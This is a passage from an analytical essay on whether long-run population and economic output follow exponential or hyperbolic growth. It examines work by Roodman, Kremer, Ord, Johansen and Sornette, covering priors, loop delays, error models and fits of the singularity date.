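Apart from some wildly irregular functions, only those of the form f(N) = s·N satisfy this for all sizes. Growth is then exponential, with B exactly zero. Von Foerster and his colleagues made this point in 1960. As Roodman puts it, if two populations each grow at the rate s, so does their union, and a theory of exponential growth need not include interactions. A slightly better food supply would change s but leave B at zero. B can differ from zero only if the bacteria affect one another, for instance by competing for scarce food.

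The bacterial argument is a good reason to expect exponential growth in a dish, but it gives no reason to expect it in the history of the world economy, because people affect one another by competing for land and copying inventions.

In *Population and Ideas* (1998), the economist Charles Jones describes research on endogenous growth as a search for the right linear differential equation, one in which a quantity grows in proportion to itself. Because so much depends on the linearity, he asks for an intuitive and compelling reason for it. He finds one in births, because people reproduce in proportion to their number. Population growth doesn't by itself make anyone richer, so the theory also needs ideas that everybody can use. Roodman cites a 2003 article by Jones for the same view and calls it sensible because it gives exponential growth a biological basis.

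If births are proportional to population, the growth rate doesn't depend on the population's size, but it can still change over time, since couples can decide to have fewer children. Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Output per person nevertheless grew fairly steadily, averaging 1.7% a year since 1820. If that rate had simply followed population growth, it would have fallen by about three-quarters.

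Inventions from abroad or a rising share of people in research could have made up the difference. But steady growth would then depend on one trend happening to offset another, which is the kind of coincidence Jones's theory was meant to avoid. Roodman allows that the last two centuries of steady growth could be a temporary departure from acceleration or the start of a slowdown.

The biological argument also cannot apply equally to all periods. In Kremer's model, the food supply limits the population, and Jones's reason for expecting an exponent of zero becomes relevant only after that limit is gone.

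### Ord's objection to the power law

The philosopher Toby Ord objects to an earlier step, the choice of a power law as the equation for growth. His paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is mainly about AI systems that help to design their successors, but its mathematics applies to any quantity whose growth depends on its level. Ord agrees that if growth follows a power law and the power is random, it has almost no chance of being exactly the one that gives exponential growth. But he argues that this conclusion then comes mostly from assuming a power law. Under a power law, all growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic and ends in a singularity, so the assumption rules out superexponential growth that never reaches one.

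Ord therefore starts from a general equation,

dA/dt = f(A)

where A is now whatever is growing and f can be almost any function. For growth to be superexponential, the growth rate f(A)/A must eventually exceed every fixed level. For a singularity, f must meet a more demanding condition. At a speed of f(A), climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to climb from the starting level A0 to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

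t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A0 to infinity

If f stays positive, a singularity occurs exactly when this integral is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

In exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many doublings take an infinite time. In power-law growth with a B of 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many take a finite time, just as the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on is finite. For any positive B, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so their total is also finite.

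In between is the case

dA/dt = A · log A

Here the growth rate is log A. In suitable units of time, A takes about 0.69 to go from 2 to 4 and about 0.095 to go from 1,024 to 2,048. The doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series grows without limit, so A doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. Its growth is doubly exponential, as in the model by Ronald Lee described earlier.

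Small changes to this function can restore the singularity. If the logarithm is squared, so that f(A) = A·(log A)², the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their total is finite. Multiplying A·log A by log(log A) instead gives faster growth than before but no singularity. Ord describes an infinite family of such functions, all of which produce faster-than-exponential growth that doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

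A function in this family can look like a power law over a limited range. For A·log A, a 1% rise in A raises the growth rate by about 1/log A per cent, so the exponent measured near a given level is 1/log A. Where log A is 10, the measured B is 0.1. If growth there is 2% a year, a power law with that exponent reaches infinity in 500 years. After 250 years, the power law has grown 1,024-fold and the A·log A curve about 660-fold, a small difference on this scale. At year 500, the A·log A curve is still finite, with a growth rate of about 5.4%, and its measured exponent has dropped below 0.04.

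The fall in the exponent doesn't rule out a singularity, because with (log A)² the exponent also falls towards zero, yet the curve reaches infinity in finite time. Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of f.

A·log A also has a possible causal explanation. In Ord's example, A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number because they learn a little from one another. Ord later found that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had preferred the same equation and explained its two factors in the same way. Kurzweil thought that doubly exponential growth was visible in the long-run data. He also liked the equation because it avoided infinity, a reason based on the equation's result rather than on the causes of growth.

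Ord admits that the functions between exponential and singular growth occupy a narrow zone, and that duplicated research or increasingly difficult discoveries could easily push growth out of it. But he thinks the zone becomes much wider once one allows for the time each round of feedback takes. For world population, A·log A has another problem, since the stripped-down version of Lee's model has nearly the same form and did badly on the record since 10,000 BCE.

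But his criticism of the power law doesn't depend on A·log A being right. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, reaches a similar conclusion from economics. Earlier research, including Growiec's own, had found that every model able to produce exponential growth needs a knife-edge condition. Growiec extends this by showing that requiring an economy to follow any exact formula, even a logistic curve that levels off, imposes at least one such condition. An exact hyperbola is also a special case. Superexponential growth has the advantage in the knife-edge argument because the comparison is between one exact value and a broad class. Most of that advantage disappears when comparing two exact formulas.

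### A lump of probability at zero

A prior can include a spike, or point mass, at a single value. For example, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a structural reason makes B exactly zero can put half the probability at zero and spread the rest over other values. Including the spike can change the conclusion a great deal.

The next table compares two priors for B. The smooth one spreads its probability evenly between −1 and 1. The other puts half its probability at zero and spreads the remaining half over the same range. The first two rows assume a long, clean series that gives an estimate for B of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05. The last two assume a short or noisy series that gives 0.3 with a standard error of 0.5. Growth is now 2% a year, so a singularity within 200 years requires a B above 0.25.

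| Estimate of B | Prior | B exactly zero | B above zero | Singularity within 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 ± 0.05 | Smooth | 0% | 66% | under 0.001% |
| 0.02 ± 0.05 | Half at zero | 94% | 4% | under 0.001% |
| 0.3 ± 0.5 | Smooth | 0% | 71% | 50% |
| 0.3 ± 0.5 | Half at zero | 59% | 29% | 20% |

With the precise estimate, the two priors give very different chances of a singularity ever happening, but both give practically no chance of one in the next 200 years. The 66% comes almost entirely from tiny exponents, which put the singularity many centuries away, and nobody should expect the equation to hold for that long. With the noisy estimate, the lump reduces the chance of a singularity within 200 years from 50% to 20%, which would matter to a forecaster. The knife-edge argument therefore matters most in practice when the data are poor. In that case, it depends on the claim that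 there is no structural reason for the exponent to be zero, which is hard to check with such data.

A lack of causal knowledge also does not automatically lead to a smooth prior for B. A report from Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Roodman worked, describes an "ignorance perspective" for people who distrust detailed explanations of why growth increased over the long term or has been roughly constant since 1900. Under this perspective, they should still give explosive growth some probability. That seems right, but how much probability depends on which parameter they claim to be ignorant about.

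A uniform prior over B represents ignorance no better than a uniform prior over φ, but the two give different chances of a large B. Spreading probability evenly over B from −1 to 1 gives a 50% chance that B is positive and a 38% chance that it exceeds 0.25. Spreading it evenly over φ from −19 to 1, in the two-input model with α = 0.9, also gives a 50% chance that B is positive, but only about a 12% chance that it exceeds 0.25, because most values of φ in that range put B close to zero.

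Justifying the lump requires a known mechanism that would keep B at zero even if the other parameters changed. Independent reproduction in well-fed bacteria is one such mechanism, and compound interest is another if the contract fixes the same rate for large and small deposits. For modern economies, the best candidate is the combination described above, in which births don't respond to output and research gets harder quickly enough. The size of the lump should then be roughly the probability that both conditions hold. A steady growth rate in the series under study is not a further reason for the lump, because the Bayes factor already accounts for that evidence.

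Putting a lump of prior probability on the hypothesis that the economy's size has no effect on its growth rate would not mean forecasting constant growth. If the mechanism ties output to population, and population growth falls, output growth should eventually fall too.

For the whole period since 10,000 BCE, putting a lump of prior probability on an exponent of exactly zero makes almost no difference. Roodman's estimate of the exponent, 0.55, is 11 standard errors from zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution and his standard error of 0.05 is right, the Bayes factor against exactly zero is about 10^25, enough to overcome even a 99.9% lump. Both conditions depend on how he modelled chance and on how reliable the oldest figures are.

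## Whether an impossible infinity counts against the model

The simplest prior argument against hyperbolic growth is that its curve ends in infinity, and nothing physical becomes infinite. A model that predicts infinitely many people, for example, must be false. If its prior probability is therefore zero, Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the data.

This argument conflates two claims: that population follows the curve all the way to its end date, and that it follows the curve for a long time and then leaves it. The impossibility of an infinite population refutes only the first, which Ord doubts anyone who works with such models believes.

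Exponential growth can't continue forever either. If today's 8.2 billion people weighed 60 kilograms each on average and their number grew by 1% a year, they would outweigh the Earth in about 3,000 years. Such limits don't prevent bacteria from multiplying exponentially for a few hours. Since neither curve can hold forever, its eventual failure is no reason to prefer one over the other for the years in which either might hold.

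Multiplying the growth rate by (1 − y/1000) adds a ceiling to the earlier example with B = 1, in which the level y starts at 1 and becomes infinite in year 100. Growth now stops when y reaches 1,000. In year 90 the original curve is at 10 and the capped curve is at 9.8, while exponential growth of 1% a year gives only 2.5. The capped curve passes 500 halfway through year 101 and then levels off. It never becomes infinite, but for the first 90 years a hyperbola describes it far better than an exponential does.

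Forecasts need separate treatment, because a hyperbola does most of its growing just before it becomes infinite. The original curve reaches 100 in year 99 and 1,000 only five weeks before infinity. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* criticises forecasts that artificial intelligence will improve itself in this way. In one model he discusses, machine intelligence is a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and infinite after 18. Thorstad argues that nobody can establish such sustained growth by projecting current rates. World population, his example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good reason to give the last part of a hyperbola a low prior probability.

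Whether infinity is impossible also depends on the quantity. Ord gives the example of the average time between a machine's failures, which becomes infinite if the machine stops failing. This means only that its success rate has reached 100%. Infinite population or output has no such harmless interpretation.

### The time each loop takes

Ord has a stronger objection about the causes of growth. In the equations used so far, every increase in the level immediately speeds up growth. Real feedback takes time. For example, a child has to grow up before having children or inventing anything. Kremer's model has no such delay because it lets population adjust to technology at once. The time a feedback loop takes to go round once is its generation time.

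Suppose a loop always takes at least a year. Then at most 100 loops fit into a century. Each adds a finite amount, and 100 finite amounts have a finite sum, so the level can't become infinite, however large each gain is. The same reasoning works for any fixed minimum loop time.

A singularity therefore requires loops that keep getting shorter. Write T_n for the length of the nth loop and ΔA_n for what it adds to the level A. Ord's theorem is that a singularity occurs exactly when

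T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite, and

ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … is infinite

The first condition allows infinitely many loops to finish by some date, and the second makes their gains add up to more than any finite level. The blow-up condition described earlier is the counterpart for equations without delays. A singularity requires both conditions. If the loops take 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, their total length is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every loop multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth loop instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years, and a singularity occurs even if the nth loop adds only 1/n to A.

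Ord illustrates the theorem with a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Imagine that AI systems do all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and that they run on those computers. Each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the loops last

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Speed doubles in every loop, so it becomes infinite at the end of year 4. The model becomes absurd before then, because the tenth loop takes about a day and a half and the twentieth takes two minutes, which is too little time to design, manufacture and install a faster chip.

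Now suppose that no loop can take less than three months. The first four loops proceed as before and finish after 3.75 years, with computers 16 times as fast as at the start. Speed then doubles every three months, which is exponential growth again, at sixteenfold a year. By year 10 the computers are about 500 million times as fast as at the start. Ord expects something similar if AI systems take over AI research. Growth would speed up while the loops were shortening, continue at a fast exponential rate once they could shorten no further, and finally level off.

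Research loops vary widely in length. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips takes decades, finding a better way to train a model takes months, and redesigning the software around a model takes seconds. He argues that the very short loops cover too little of the process to sustain an explosion by themselves. Older kinds of research also had minimum times. For example, a farmer who tried a new seed had to wait for the harvest.

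The minimum is much longer for human generations. In the next table, the B = 1 example grows in steps, and the gain in each step depends on the level at the start of that step.

| Length of each loop | Year 50 | Year 75 | Year 100 | Year 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 2.00 | 4.00 | infinite | none |
| 1 year | 1.97 | 3.80 | 30 | a number with about 700,000 digits |
| 25 years | 1.64 | 2.31 | 3.65 | 6.99 |

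With loops of one year, the original curve is a good approximation for most of the century, but the explosion comes a few years later than on that curve and never reaches infinity. With loops of 25 years, the level is still below 4 in year 100, but it is accelerating and passes a trillion by year 250. Both of the lower rows show superexponential growth without a singularity, which Ord regards as the normal result when feedback takes time. Roodman similarly calls the infinity an artefact of treating growth as continuous, but notes that output could still become enormous.

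The delay has little effect while growth is slow. At 0.1% a year, a population grows by only 2.5% in 25 years, so treating growth as continuous hardly changes the result. At 2% a year, it grows by 64% in the same time, so the approximation makes a large difference. Ord's objection therefore rules out the end of the population hyperbola and weakens the case for its last century or so, but it barely affects the case for the preceding millennia.

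Dividing growth into steps doesn't remove a singularity if the steps keep shortening. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted a hyperbola to the pace of 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. In their continuous model, the pace becomes infinite in about 2058. When they instead calculated the milestones one at a time, the next two fell in 2045 and 2065. They call the second prediction speculative, but cite it as evidence that the idea of a singularity doesn't apply to a model with separate steps. In their calculation, though, each interval is about two-thirds as long as the one before. Continuing it gives infinitely many milestones by about 2103, so by Ord's theorem the model with separate steps still has a singularity, at a later date.

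### What the end date might mean

Few people who calculate an end date expect anything to become infinite on that date, so they have to explain what the date means. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, interpret it as a change of regime. They fitted a power-law curve to world population over the last two thousand years, with waves that get shorter as the end date approaches, and got a date of 2052, give or take 10 years.

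Johansen and Sornette compare population growth to a coin spinning on a table. As the coin settles, its motion speeds up, and in an idealised model it would go through infinitely many rotations in a finite time. A real coin accelerates until friction abruptly stops it. They argue that friction and the limited size of any real system similarly round off the singularity in population growth. The population growth rate peaked around 1970, about 80 years before the singularity they predict. Since 80 years is only 4% of the period they studied, they count the slowdown as the start of the predicted transition. They also think that no further invention of the familiar kind can prevent this transition, because invention is part of what drives the acceleration.

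Almost any outcome would fit this interpretation. Population would stay on the curve if growth sped up, and a slowdown would count as rounding off. The proposed scenarios for what comes next include a severe recession, a smooth transition to an ecologically sustainable economy and, after the settlement of other planets, a new acceleration. A hypothesis gains little support from any one of these outcomes if it allows all of them. The coin is a better case because physicists know about friction from other evidence and can say which way it will act.

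The evidence for the end date is also weak. Johansen and Sornette fitted a population curve with seven adjustable numbers to at most 19 data points. A curve fitted to the Dow Jones share index gave 2053, almost the same date as their main population fit, and they found this striking. But other curves fitted the index almost equally well and gave 2046 and 2067.

Roodman, whose own fit gives a median explosion year of 2047, suggests that the infinities may mean human society is unstable and could either explode or collapse. He shows that a small change to the last section's simulation can turn its economic explosion into a collapse. In the new version, natural resources grow slowly on their own, but economic activity depletes them. The explosion begins about 1,000 years earlier, but then resources collapse and output falls to zero. Output in a model can therefore accelerate for thousands of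 years without going to infinity.

This interpretation has better causal support than a change of regime, because it follows from a model in which every input depends on output. But Roodman points out that the model has fixed rules for how much society invests in each input, whereas people who saw resources running out would presumably change their behaviour. Forecasters also can't infer the direction or date of the next change from instability. The interpretation does give them reason to assign more probability to both very fast growth and collapse than a steady trend would suggest.

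Others take the end date as a sign that growth must slow down before then. Bellina and colleagues object that the simple models contain none of the limits that would cause a slowdown, so the date has practically nothing to do with when one will happen. This objection goes too far. If growth follows the B = 1 curve until it hits a limit, it stops in year 50 when the limit is twice the starting level, in year 90 when it is 10 times that level, and just before year 100 when it is 1,000 times. The end date is therefore the latest time at which growth can leave the curve, and it is a close estimate of when that will happen if the limit is far above the present level. But we can't tell whether the limit is that high without separate knowledge of it.

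### Dates that move with the forecaster

A projected end date also depends on when the forecast is made. Johansen and Sornette repeated their population fit without the most recent observations, and once with a newer one added.

| Data up to | Projected end date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| late 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

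They treated the first result as an outlier and based their range of 2042 to 2062 on the rest. But that result used data up to 1970, the only set that ended before the long fall in the growth rate, and its date was much closer to the 1960 forecast. Over the next three decades, the predicted date moved 28 years later, so it stayed roughly 60 years away.

Bellina and colleagues conclude that a reliable date for the singularity is almost impossible to estimate. They misread the 1960 paper's margins of error for Charlemagne and Napoleon as how long each would have expected to wait for it, but their own results support the conclusion well enough. Besides 2058 for the milestones, they got 2048 for world output, 2084 for world population and 2016 for a similar list of 20 turning points in the history of life and civilisation. The last date had passed before they published it. For population they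 give an error of only 0.6 years, although their date is 57 years later than the one from 1960. The error accounts for scatter around the curve but not for the chance that the curve is wrong.

How the predicted date of the singularity moves is evidence about whether growth is hyperbolic. On a hyperbola with B = 1, the number of years left is 1 divided by the growth rate. If growth is hyperbolic, the rate rises just fast enough to keep the date fixed. If growth is exponential at 2% a year, the calculation always gives 50 years, so the date recedes by one year every year. If the growth rate falls, the date recedes faster. The growth rate of world population peaked in 1968, when it implied a singularity in 2016. Today's rate implies one in about 111 years.

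A receding singularity date is therefore evidence against a hyperbola, but it doesn't imply that growth has stopped accelerating. In the example with 25-year loops, growth accelerates throughout, yet a straight line through the latest two values of 1/y projects a singularity in year 125 if drawn in year 25, and in year 143 if drawn in year 100. The growth rate in that example never falls, so a delay in the loop can't explain why world population growth has slowed.

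## Fitting the curves with an explicit account of chance

All the exponents and end dates discussed so far come from curves that miss some of the data. The 1960 hyperbola, for instance, missed the typical population estimate by about 7%. Whether such errors count against a curve depends on what caused them, so comparing two curves requires a theory of the errors as well as a theory of growth.

Suppose someone claims that world population follows

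N(t) = f(t) + e(t)

where f is a curve and e is whatever the curve leaves unexplained. If e can be anything, the equation is true of every curve. Even a population that stays at 1 billion forever fits, with an error of 7.2 billion for today. The claim becomes testable only when it restricts the errors. The usual restriction is that they are independent draws from one distribution with a mean of zero, so that one error gives no clue to the next. The constant curve then fails immediately, because its errors are all negative before about 1800 and all positive since.

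### Errors that come in runs

Most wrong curves are less obviously wrong. In the earlier worked example with B = 1, suppose we read a value off the hyperbola every five years from year 0 to year 50. The exponential that best fits the logarithms of these 11 values is off by about 2% on average and never by more than 4%, which looks like an excellent fit.

The misses are tiny, but their order shows that the exponential is the wrong curve. The readings lie above it at the first three dates, below it at the next six and above it at the last two. If five positive and six negative misses fell in random order, they would form three or fewer unbroken runs only about 2% of the time. Statisticians call this resemblance between neighbouring errors serial correlation.

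With only 11 readings, random errors of 7% would hide most of this pattern. Runs can also appear around the right curve if a shock has lasting effects. A society that loses a third of its people and much of its knowledge may stay below its old path for centuries, so all the estimates from those centuries will fall on the same side of the curve. Interpreting the runs therefore requires an assumption about how a shock affects later growth.

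### Fitting the level or the growth rate

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted population as a function of the date. Roodman finds it unclear how they did this in the age of the slide rule, and guesses that they first chose the end date somewhat informally. Once that date is fixed, the logarithm of population is a linear function of the logarithm of the years left, so ordinary least squares can estimate the other parameters. Most later writers, including Johansen and Sornette, also fitted the level as a function of the date. Roodman says they don't describe their methods precisely or produce standard errors.

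This procedure treats each shock as a temporary departure from the curve, so its best forecast for the century after a catastrophe is still the old curve. That contradicts the causal story behind hyperbolic growth, in which growth depends on size. The next table shows the same B = 1 curve when a single shock in year 50 removes or adds a third of the level.

| Shock in year 50 | Level just after | Level in year 80 | Infinite at |
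|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 5.00 | year 100 |
| Loss of a third | 1.33 | 2.22 | year 125 |
| Gain of a third | 2.67 | 13.33 | year 87.5 |

The loss postpones the singularity by 25 years, and by year 80 the level is less than half what it would have been. Under exponential growth, the level would have stayed a third lower. The gain changes the level in year 80 more than the loss does. When gains and losses continue to occur, the possible levels spread out, with a long tail of very high values.

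If size causes growth, it makes more sense to relate the growth rate to the level at the time than to relate the level to the calendar, since the calendar doesn't cause anything. (A one-variable equation can exaggerate how long a loss lasts. In Kremer's model, the population would recover from a plague that left technology untouched.)

Kremer did relate growth to the level. For each pair of neighbouring dates in his population series, he calculated the average annual growth rate and explained it by the population at the earlier date. In Roodman's notation, the regression is

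growth rate from one date to the next = s·y^B + δ + e

where y is the population at the earlier date, δ is a constant rate of growth or decline that doesn't depend on size, and e is the error. A catastrophe now lowers y for the next interval, so its effect carries forward. Using data from 1 million BCE to 1960, just before the worldwide fall in birth rates, Kremer estimated B at 1.22 with a standard error of 0.112. Another version of his regression gave 1.03.

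The regression is still inconsistent, because it applies an equation of the same form, with a simple error added, to every interval. The intervals in Kremer's series range from about a decade to hundreds of thousands of years. If that form is exactly right for growth over five years, it can't be exactly right for growth over ten, because a lucky shock in the first five years raises the level, which raises expected growth in the next five. The regression also misses the uneven spread of outcomes in the table. Roodman points out that such a method may attribute thin tails to a process that has fat ones.

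### Roodman's stochastic model

Roodman's technical paper, which is dated June 2020 and went on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, deals with this by letting shocks arrive at every instant. Its subject is GWP, with data that end in 2019. The equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B))·dW

This is a stochastic differential equation, in which Y is GWP and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The part in brackets is average growth, which consists of the power law used throughout and a constant rate δ. The last part represents chance. In it, dW is a random step with mean zero and variance dt, independent of all earlier steps, and the constant σ sets the size of the shocks. Every shock becomes part of Y and so affects all later growth.

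Dividing by Y shows that the random part of the growth rate is proportional to Y^(B/2). The same B therefore determines how fast both the average growth rate and its fluctuations rise with GWP. This link has no causal basis. Roodman chose it because it allows an exact solution, and he warns that it may misjudge how random economic history has been.

The solution uses the quantity Y^(−B), which followed a straight line down to zero in the simple hyperbolic model. With shocks, it fluctuates as it falls, and if it reaches zero, GWP becomes infinite. William Feller studied this kind of random path in 1951. His formulas give the probability distribution of GWP at the next date, given its current value, whether that date is nine years away or 5,000. Roodman then used maximum likelihood to choose the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the observed series most probable, with each observation conditional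 on the one before.

He compared it with Kremer's least-squares method on artificial histories, generated with a known B of 0.552 and sampled at dates spaced like the real ones. His own estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias. The least-squares estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 and were too high by 0.019 on average. He acknowledges that maximum likelihood was bound to do better, since his model had produced the histories. Inconsistency makes Kremer's method less precise, but with so little bias, it seems unlikely to explain an estimate as high as 1.22.

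Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series.

| Data | Observations | B (standard error) | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 100 | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 38 | 0.630 (0.041) | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 97 | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 35 | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 |

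He mildly prefers the last version. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the period before language, when ideas could not spread in the modern way. Yearly data contain booms and slumps that soon reverse, which would make the model underestimate the tendency to accelerate. These reasons are sensible, but the choice matters, because switching to yearly data lowers B by 2.5 times the preferred version's standard error and delays the projected explosion by 26 years.

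In the preferred version, randomness greatly changes when output explodes. Roodman plotted 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE. One explodes by 3000 BCE, while others still haven't exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion year is 1527. He had hoped that including chance would make an explosion possible without making it inevitable, but the probability that output never explodes is about 1.6 in 10 billion for histories starting in 10,000 BCE and about 1 in 10^69 for those starting from 2019 GWP.

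The median of 2047 has a 95% range of 16 years either way because the data determine the parameters imprecisely. Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if the estimated parameters were exactly right, only 90% of the explosions in the model would fall between about 2039 and 2059.

### Checks on the estimate

The early GWP figures are rough, so Roodman tested what would happen if they were all too high or all too low. He divided the oldest figures by about 2.7 and reduced the adjustment gradually to about 1% for the newest. This lowered B to 0.49 and moved the median explosion date to 2050. Multiplying by the same factors raised B to 0.62 and gave a median date of 2043. A smooth error hardly affects the conclusion, though errors that differ from one date to the next could affect it more.

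He also tried a GWP series compiled by the economist Brad De Long, which fills the gaps in ancient incomes differently. It ends in 2000, so he cut his own series off that year too. His own data then gave a B of 0.60 and a median explosion year of 2031, while De Long's gave 0.52 and 2022.

Changing the source of the data therefore made only a moderate difference to B. The singularity dates are less reassuring, because the one from De Long's data has already passed. Including the years from 2000 to 2019 also moved the median from Roodman's own series back 16 years, from 2031 to 2047.

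Another problem with the fits that start in 1 million BCE is that they make takeoff very unlikely. With yearly data after 1950, the model gives the economy of that time a 97.8% chance of never taking off, and it took off in only one of 99 simulated histories. Roodman offers two explanations. Humanity may have been very lucky, which shouldn't surprise us because only a lucky species would be around to study its own growth. Or the model is seriously incomplete, which he thinks it surely is. The second explanation is more useful, because one could use the first to defend any model that gave our existence a low probability.

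### Where the model misses

If the model is right, each observation should be equally likely to fall at any percentile of the distribution predicted from the observation before it, and the percentiles should be independent. In the preferred version, the percentiles are spread evenly enough to pass a standard test (p = 0.49), though Roodman cautions that 35 observations may be too few to reveal a problem. But they fail the test for independence (p = 0.007). They rise steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913, and fall steadily from 1960.

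Converting his estimates into growth rates shows the size of the misses. In the next table, the expected rate is the model's average growth rate at the GWP of each period's first year.

| Period | Expected growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 CE | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
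| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

Growth was faster than the model predicts for most of the time from 1820 to 1980 and has been slower since. At the 2019 level of GWP, the model's expected growth rate is about 7%, roughly twice the actual rate of the 2010s. The forecast of a singularity in 2047 depends on growth jumping to that rate. In the model, growth depends only on the current level of GWP, so decades of slow growth affect the forecast only by leaving GWP lower and slightly changing the estimated parameters. If we start from the actual rate of 3.6% and keep B at 0.55, the singularity comes around 2070.

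These comparisons use parameters that Roodman estimated from the whole series, including the years under test. For a fairer test, he refitted the model to the data before each date and simulated GWP at that date. With data up to 1700, actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. A result at least that extreme, in either direction, has a probability of about 0.1, which isn't remarkable on its own. But the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those fits included the earlier surge. Among 14 independent percentiles, three in a row above the 90th would occur about 1% of the time. The four values since 1990 were all at low percentiles.

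Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than one would predict from earlier history. Independent errors in the GWP figures are a poor explanation for these runs of misses in the same direction. If the figure for one date is too high, growth before it looks too fast and growth after it looks too slow, so the misses should tend to alternate. Runs would result from lasting influences on growth, such as good institutions that survive for a century, but also from a lasting jump to a new growth rate, as in step-change models, and serial correlation alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

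The model's treatment of chance also makes the recent slowdown look less surprising than it should. At the GWP of 2019, the preferred estimates imply that random shocks to a single year's growth have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Even the version fitted to yearly data implies about 5 points. In Roodman's series, annual growth since 1950 has stayed between about −1% and 7%. Shocks this large give growth as slow as that of the 2010s roughly a one in four chance in the model, although the expected rate was much higher. This is a milder form of the problem with unrestricted errors, because overestimating randomness hides part of the curve's failure.

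### What the standard error leaves out

The standard error of 0.05 measures how much the estimate of B would vary if history ran many times under Roodman's equation and he fitted the same equation to 35 observations each time. It does not account for the possibility that the equation is wrong. In a note to his less technical account, Roodman says his simulations allow for chance and imprecise parameters, but not for uncertainty about the structure of the model.

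The standard errors on estimates for world population don't show how much the exponent can change under another reasonable analysis. Kremer's estimate is 1.22, with a range of 1.00 to 1.44 (two standard errors on either side). Roodman's model, fitted to population from 10,000 BCE to 2019, gives 0.56, with a range of 0.42 to 0.69, which doesn't overlap with Kremer's. Part of the difference comes from the periods covered, since Kremer began much earlier and stopped before population growth slowed. The rest comes from different assumptions about chance and different weights on the observations.

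A model that plainly fails can also produce a precise estimate. Roodman applied his equation to GWP per person, though he considers it less suitable there because income per person also depends on population. He got a B of 1.70, five standard errors above zero, and a statistical test firmly rejected exponential growth. Yet in the median simulated history starting in 10,000 BCE, income per person explodes around 6800 BCE.

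The Bayes factor of 10^25 given earlier for GWP assumed that the normal distribution holds even at B = 0, which is 11 standard errors from the estimate. Roodman's direct test doesn't need this assumption. He fitted a rival model with s set to zero, so that average growth is exponential, and compared how probable each model made the data. His test statistic of 61.7 means that the best accelerating fit makes the data about 25 trillion times as probable as the best exponential fit does, which is equivalent to about 8 standard errors rather than 11.

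If the model is right, the evidence against exponential growth is still overwhelming. Someone who began with odds of a billion to one in favour of exponential growth would end with odds of about 25,000 to one against it. A full Bayes factor, which averages over the possible parameters of each model, might be somewhat smaller, but only an extraordinary prior would reverse the result.

Allowing for serial correlation doesn't make the exponential consistent with the data either. When errors come in runs, 35 observations contain less information than 35 independent ones, so the true standard error is larger than 0.05. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, the standard error rises to about 0.085 by a common rule of thumb, and zero is still more than 6 standard errors from the estimate. Zero would be within 2 standard errors only if the 35 observations contained about as much information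 as one independent observation.

So only a dispute about the equation or the data could change the result. The exponential in Roodman's test has the same average growth rate in 10,000 BCE as in 2019, which hardly anyone believes. Rejecting it doesn't rule out several eras of steady growth at different rates. His own equation also uses the same s and B for foragers, farmers and industrial economies. A causal prior can favour one equation over another, but it has little influence on B once someone has accepted the equation and the GWP figures.

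## How reliable the early data are and how to weight them

The exponents and end dates in the last section come from series that begin in 10,000 BCE or earlier, thousands of years before any government took a census. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel tried to trace the sources of such early figures and concluded that most of the figures are extremely unreliable. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

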